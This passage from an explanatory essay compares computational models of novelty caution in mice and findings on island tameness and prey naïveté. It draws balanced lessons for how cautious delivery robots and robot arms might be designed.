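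The signal also seems to measure an error about threat instead of an error about what the animal sees. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a new object starts with a default threat value that depends on its physical intensity, before the mouse has any experience of it. The mouse then learns from each safe visit. A simplified version needs two places, the object itself and a spot nearby. After each visit, the mouse updates the threat it expects at each:

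nearby ← nearby + 0.2 × (object − nearby)

object ← object + 0.2 × (0 − object)

The zero is the harm that actually occurred. In the first line, the difference between the two threats corresponds to the dopamine signal when the mouse reaches the object. Suppose one mouse starts with a threat value of 1 for the object and another with 0.5.

| Safe visits | Object (starts at 1) | Nearby (starts at 0) | Nearby, if the object starts at 0.5 |
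|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The threat a mouse expects near the object rises before it falls, although nothing bad ever happens. If mice stay away once the expected threat exceeds 0.35, the more fearful of the two stops after its third visit and so misses the further safe visits that would have lowered the expected threat. The other mouse never reaches the limit and eventually relaxes. Akiti and colleagues also include uncertainty about the threat, which explains why even a mouse that expects little danger begins with a cautious inspection.

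Their data don't prove this model, because a second one they tried also reproduced the variety of behaviour. In that model, the dopamine signal encourages inspection at moderate levels and avoidance at high ones.

### Why some mice never get close

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration*, explain the behaviour of the same 26 mice with a model in which a mouse plans ahead and weighs its curiosity about the object against the chance that a predator will notice it there. The object is harmless and there is no predator, but the mouse doesn't know that. They divided the mice into 12 brave ones, which came to approach confidently and later visited less often, 5 intermediate ones, which approached confidently at a steady rate, and 9 timid ones, which never approached confidently.

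If θⱼ is the chance that a predator notices the mouse at step j of a visit, having missed it until then, the chance that it notices the mouse by step τ is

h = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

The first step carries no risk. The mouse has a belief about each θ, the danger at a given step, and updates it after every safe visit. Suppose two mice both estimate θ₂ at 25%, but the flexible mouse holds this belief as if it rested on 2 earlier visits and the firm mouse as if it rested on 20. After n safe visits of two steps, their estimates are 0.5/(2 + n) and 5/(20 + n), respectively. The firm mouse also expects more danger at the third step, putting θ₃ at 30% compared with the flexible mouse's 20%.

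| Expected chance of being noticed | Flexible mouse | Firm mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step visit, at first | 25% | 25% |
| Three-step visit, at first | 40% | 48% |
| Two-step visit, after ten safe two-step visits | 4% | 17% |
| Three-step visit, after ten safe two-step visits | 23% | 42% |

If both mice accept a risk of up to 35%, the flexible mouse makes a longer visit after one safe short visit, while the firm mouse needs 50. The firm mouse can learn about θ₃ only from longer visits, so its caution keeps it from testing that part of its belief. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Each visit also uses up some of the mouse's curiosity, which recovers slowly while it is away. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach confidently, but the experiment ended too soon to check.

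They also let the mice differ in their attitude to risk, using the conditional value at risk. This measure is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases, so a smaller α means more caution. Suppose a visit is worth 2 points with a probability of 95% and −20 with a probability of 5%. The ordinary average is 0.9, so the visit is worthwhile. With α = 0.25, the worst quarter of cases contains all of the bad 5% and another 20% of good ones, and its average is

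(0.05 × −20 + 0.20 × 2) / 0.25 = −2.4

so the mouse stays away. A mouse with an ordinary attitude to risk that believes the danger is 20% instead of 5% would calculate 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20, which is also −2.4. An observer could not tell the two mice apart.

Shen and Dayan had the same problem with the real mice. Their model fitted the behaviour as well with only the beliefs about danger varying as with both the beliefs and α varying, but it fitted less well with only α varying. The model had nine adjustable numbers for each mouse, fitted to a few averages such as the length and frequency of its visits, so a good fit shows that the behaviour is consistent with this trade-off, not that mice calculate it. In principle, long experience would separate the two explanations, because the pessimistic mouse would learn that the danger is 5% and start visiting, while the risk-averse one would still stay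 away.

### Animals that are not cautious enough

Animals on remote islands with few predators often lose their defences, a pattern biologists call island tameness. This loss can be fatal when people introduce new predators. *What Need for Speed?* reports that more than 60% of recent recorded extinctions were on islands, and links feral cats alone to at least 48 extinctions of island species. The earlier decision rule favours caution towards novelty most strongly where familiar surroundings are very safe, provided that new things there are dangerous. On these islands, new things were not dangerous for a long time, so defences that used energy and feeding time were of little use.

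Island animals are not always tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that when researchers tried to catch lizards, 58.2% of those they chased on seven islands escaped, against 14.4% on the nearby mainland. The island lizards generally fled earlier and faster. The paper's title raises one possible reason, that people had collected too many of them.

Prey naïveté is the failure to recognize a new predator or to respond to it properly. *Novel predators emit novel cues* reports that introduced predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators do, and that researchers commonly attribute this to naïveté. Introduced predators often smell, look or sound unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't make these prey cautious enough. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* distinguishes prey that don't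 recognize the predator from prey that recognize it but respond in the wrong way, for instance by freezing in front of a hunter that follows scent. In a robot, the first failure would correspond to a missed alarm and the second to an unsuitable backup policy.

According to *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, prey can lose their recognition of predators within 130 years of isolation and regain it within one generation after those predators return. Skinks on one island avoided newly arrived black rats, perhaps because another species of rat had lived there for about 3,000 years. Experience of a similar danger may therefore protect against a new one, as it did for some of the hazard detectors described earlier.

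Too much caution also has drawbacks. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let 24 thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water. In some sessions, a "monster" at the far end of the arena moved back and forth and made a loud noise when a mouse crossed an invisible line. It never hurt the mice. Most mice gave up the water on their first encounter, and on later trials that day they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over several sessions they learned to get the water again. They still ran back to the shelter faster than when there was no monster, so they had apparently not forgotten the threat.

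### What a designer might copy

None of these experiments tested whether a robot would benefit from copying animals. The ideas they share with machine learning originated there. Akiti and colleagues took the default threat value from a technique for speeding up reinforcement learning, and Shen and Dayan modelled mice with methods designed for artificial agents. The case for copying an animal's behaviour in a robot depends on whether the reasons for that behaviour also apply to robots.

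**Approaching in stages.** Besides fleeing or carrying on, a mouse can approach something unfamiliar, look at it and withdraw, apparently having already chosen its retreat. The delivery robot could similarly slow down near something unfamiliar and view it from another angle, while staying in states from which it can still stop.

A rat can test an unfamiliar food by eating a little of it, because a small dose does little harm and any illness follows soon enough for the rat to learn from it. Similarly, a robot arm could push an unfamiliar object gently with a soft gripper and check whether it tips. But some hazards, such as falling down a staircase, can't be tested on a small scale.

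**Starting with a suitable level of caution.** Uninjured young fish became wary after detecting injuries to others. Engineers could similarly set a robot's initial caution from accident records in comparable buildings. But a level of caution that suited a safe place can be badly wrong after conditions change, as island species show.

**Relaxing with experience.** Safe experience should reduce caution only about the danger it tested. Crossing a wet floor at walking pace teaches a robot only part of what it needs to know about braking there at full speed. Similarly, in Shen and Dayan's model, safe short visits make a long visit seem less dangerous but leave the danger of its extra steps untested. The model also predicts that forced exposure would speed up learning, and the supervised first trip suggested earlier would be one form of such exposure. The mice that fetched water despite the monster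 suggest that it can also be useful for an agent to resume its task while staying ready to retreat quickly.

Shen and Dayan suggest that cautious animals might benefit from watching bolder ones. Robots could do this more easily because one robot can send its recordings to all the others. However, a new danger may kill only some of an animal population because some individuals are timid. A fleet that shares everything it learns has no timid members, so a new danger could destroy all of it.

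Evolution also adjusts caution through deaths, and some species died out before they could adapt. A company can't accept injured patients to find the right threshold. An animal's caution mainly protects the animal, whereas a robot's has to protect people, who may be in danger when the robot is not. The dopamine signal is stronger for large, loud and intense things, which may be a reasonable way to detect predators but would be little help in detecting a glass door.

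Finally, others can exploit an animal's habit of relaxing. Shen and Dayan note that a clever predator would wait until its prey was convinced that a place was safe. Someone could likewise get past a robot's alarm by presenting a harmless version of a hazard many times until the robot stopped reacting. A designer could limit this by setting a minimum level of caution for known hazards, which no amount of safe experience could lower, though this would not help with a hazard that nobody had listed.
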